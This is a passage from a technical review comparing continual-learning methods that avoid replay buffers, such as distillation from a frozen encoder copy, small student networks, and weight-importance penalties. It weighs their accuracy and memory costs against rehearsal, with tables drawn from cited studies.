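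The digit version needs no autoencoder and is more relevant to small devices. A map with 100 units reached 88.0%, three percentage points more than the continual map reached with 225, but it had the advantage of ten passes over the data and task boundaries that marked when to generate old examples. Vaidya and colleagues also store a mean and a variance for every unit and suggest using them for replay, so a continual map could add generative replay without storing anything more.

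### Distillation from an old copy

For encoders, one of the main alternatives to replay is projected distillation, which CaSSLe introduced in 2021 along with another method from the same period. It protects the features without requiring them to stay the same:

1. At the end of a task, the program saves a frozen copy of the encoder.
2. During the next task, each new image passes through both the current encoder and the copy, which gives features $z$ and $z_{\text{old}}$.
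3. A small extra network $g$ tries to predict $z_{\text{old}}$ from $z$.
4. The program adds a penalty for poor predictions to the usual self-supervised loss.

With a SimSiam-style loss, the penalty is $-\cos(g(z), z_{\text{old}})$. If training rotates the features of cats and dogs by 90 degrees, $g$ can learn to rotate them back and the penalty stays low. The penalty rises if training maps every animal to the same point, because no $g$ can then recover the differences between them. Masip and colleagues report that matching the old features directly, without $g$, severely limits what an encoder can still learn.

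Distillation tests old knowledge only on new images. If a car moves to a city without trams, the loss does not directly measure whether the encoder can still recognise them. A buffer with a few tram images would provide that check.

The frozen copy also takes memory. Many studies use ResNet-18, a network with about 11.5 million weights, so a copy takes 46 MB at 32 bits per weight. The same space would hold 15,000 raw CIFAR-10 images, or about 59,000 of the compressed codes in Hypnos. Because the copy never trains, it could be stored at eight bits per weight, which would reduce it to 11.5 MB.

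Distillation takes less computation than replay. Its extra forward pass adds about a third to the work of a training step, while pairing every new image with a replayed one doubles it.

CaSSLe needs a signal that a task has ended so it can save the copy. CLA, the single-pass method of Cignoni and colleagues, needs no such signal because it uses a moving average of the encoder's weights instead, but it also keeps a buffer. According to Masip and colleagues, CLA helps mainly early in training and gains little from extra computation.

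### Small students instead of a full copy

*Unsupervised Continual Clustering via Forward-Backward Knowledge Distillation* (Sadeghi, Soleimani and colleagues, 2026) describes FBCC, a method that keeps several small networks instead of a single old copy that has to hold the knowledge of every earlier task. One large network, the teacher, learns every task. After each task, a small network called a student learns to reproduce the teacher's features for that task and is then frozen. During later tasks, the teacher must keep its features close enough to those of the students that small predictor networks can convert one into the other.

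The teacher is a ResNet-18, and each student has about 1.2 million weights. FBCC keeps only the most recent students, at most half as many as there are tasks. It also learns to assign images to clusters, while most competing methods learn features and use a separate program for clustering. The table gives clustering accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet-100 |
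|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMP (replay) | 56.4 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 32.7 |
| CaSSLe | 40.6 | 36.7 | 17.5 | 41.5 |
| FBCC without distillation | 67.5 | 32.5 | 14.3 | 37.2 |
| FBCC | 75.3 | 38.7 | 18.4 | 43.3 |

On CIFAR-10, FBCC leads CaSSLe by 35 points, and 27 of these remain when the students' influence is removed, so most of the lead comes from training the network to cluster. The students add about eight points on CIFAR-10 and four to six on the other data sets. They also did better than a single full copy of the old teacher, which gave 70.7% on CIFAR-10.

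Sadeghi and colleagues count 15.1 million weights for FBCC on CIFAR-10 and 29 million for CaSSLe. The FBCC figure exactly matches the teacher plus three students, without the predictors and other small networks. Two copies of ResNet-18 have only 23 million weights, so the CaSSLe figure seems to include more than the encoders. The three students together take 14 MB, much less than a full copy of ResNet-18.

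FBCC is hard to use in a car because the program has to know when each task ends and how many clusters the task contains. By the same rule, a sequence of 50 tasks would also need 25 students, which together would be larger than the teacher.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Weight regularization leaves the features free and restricts the weights. Its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation. In the usual version, which keeps only one importance value per weight, the penalty is

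$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^\ast)^2$$

where $F_i$ is the weight's importance to the old tasks, $\theta_i^\ast$ is its old value and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

In the two-weight model, the penalty splits the error between examples A and B. After training on A, both weights are 1 and both have an importance of 1. With $\lambda$ at 1 and half the squared error as the loss, training on B ends at the weights (0, 1). The output for A is then 1 instead of 2, and the output for B is 0 instead of −1. A stronger penalty would reduce the error on A but increase the error on B.

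Yet the weights (−1, 3) fit both examples. The penalty blocks them because it treats each weight separately, although only the sum of the two weights matters for A. The full importance matrix would allow one weight to fall as the other rose, but for 11.5 million weights it would have more than 100 trillion entries.

The simple version stores two extra values per weight, its importance and its old value. For ResNet-18 that is 92 MB, twice as much as a frozen copy. It adds very little computation to each step, but the program has to estimate the importances at the end of each task. Masip and colleagues conclude that such penalties sometimes preserve more earlier learning than other methods but learn new data poorly. Madaan and colleagues had similarly mixed results with Synaptic Intelligence, another such penalty.

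In *UCLIR*, Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues (2026) split the network into separate autoencoders to try to make the simple penalty more accurate. The penalty ignores interactions between weights, which is harmless for weights in different autoencoders because they never affect the same output, but remains a problem for weights in the same autoencoder. One version uses three autoencoders with filters of different sizes, and the other uses five that each process a different region of the image.

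The better version of UCLIR reached 97.8% on digits in five tasks, 61.2% on CIFAR-10 and 21.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. The best supervised replay methods in the comparison scored 94.6%, 49.0% and 13.9%. However, UCLIR's scores come from a linear classifier trained with labels after the features were fixed, while the replay methods had to train their classifiers as the classes arrived, which is harder.

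Other results in the paper give reason to doubt that the penalties and the splitting were responsible for UCLIR's performance. On a sequence of five different data sets, training without protection against forgetting scored 69.3% and UCLIR scored 68.2% when the classifier had to choose among all classes. UCLIR was clearly better, at 72.4% against 55.8%, only when the classifier knew which data set an image came from. On CIFAR-10, the version with three autoencoders scored about 44% in one of its five runs and about 65% in the other four. Its main result is 61.2%, but a separate test of the method's parts gives 84.1% for the same three autoencoders and 65.5% for one. If the main result is right, one autoencoder did at least as well as three.

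### Memory compared with a buffer

The table shows how much each method has to store in addition to the network in use, a ResNet-18 with 32-bit weights. The images are from CIFAR-10.

| Method | What the device keeps | Extra memory | Needs task boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight regularization | Old weights and importances | 92 MB | Usually |
| CaSSLe | Frozen copy of the encoder | 46 MB | Yes |
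| FBCC, five tasks | Three students | 14 MB | Yes |
| Rehearsal | 2,000 raw images | 6 MB | No |

The order of memory use would change with larger images, because the space needed for old weights does not depend on image size. Two thousand colour images of 128 by 128 pixels take 98 MB, slightly more than the values for weight regularization. Compressed codes would take 1.6 MB but require frozen early layers. Leaving out replay therefore does not necessarily save memory, and it saves most when the images are large and the network is small.

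### The accuracy lost without replay

*Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest measurements of what replay adds, although it used labels. A network that had already trained on a different collection of sensor recordings learned to recognise 12 activities, such as walking, from wearable motion sensors. It received data from eight people, one person at a time.

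Their own method freezes this network and trains only the classifier and a set of gates. A gate multiplies each feature channel by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, so it can weaken a feature but not create a new one. The table compares this method with other ways of training the same network. The replay buffers held 500 samples.

| Training | Final accuracy | Average forgetting |
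|---|---|---|
| Whole network, no protection | 56.7% | 39.7 points |
| Whole network, elastic weight consolidation | 66.2% | 29.8 points |
| Frozen network with gates | 77.7% | 16.2 points |
| Frozen network with gates and replay | 84.3% | 6.1 points |
| Whole network with replay | 90.1% | 6.3 points |
| All data at once | 92.8% | – |

Training the whole network with replay beat the gated method by 12.4 points, and by 10 to 15 points on three similar data sets. Replay explains only part of that gap, because the two methods also trained different parts of the network. Adding replay to the frozen network closed 6.6 points of the gap. Most of the rest comes from training the whole network, which helped only with replay because the whole network forgot far more without it. Freezing also mattered more than the gates, since the frozen network reached 76.5% without them.

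Azghan and colleagues argue that a buffer may take too much storage on a watch or fitness band. Their buffer took 10.3 MB, about a third as much as the network's 7.4 million weights. They list no stored data for elastic weight consolidation, but its two extra values per weight would take about 60 MB, nearly six times as much as the buffer. Its accuracy was also 24 points lower. Their method saves more during training, where freezing the network reduced peak memory from 764 MB to 561 MB and the time per step by 40%. A device without the resources to train the whole network could still add the buffer to the gated version.

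Privacy is a stronger objection to the replay buffer, because raw motion recordings can reveal a person's health and daily routine. A frozen network with gates does not store these recordings.

Omitting replay may well do less harm to self-supervised encoders, which often forget less to begin with. In the co-observation experiments, CaSSLe gave Barlow Twins most of the benefit of the largest buffer without storing any images. However, those experiments used randomly divided data, whereas the people in the sensor study differed from one another, much as conditions for a car might differ between cities or seasons.
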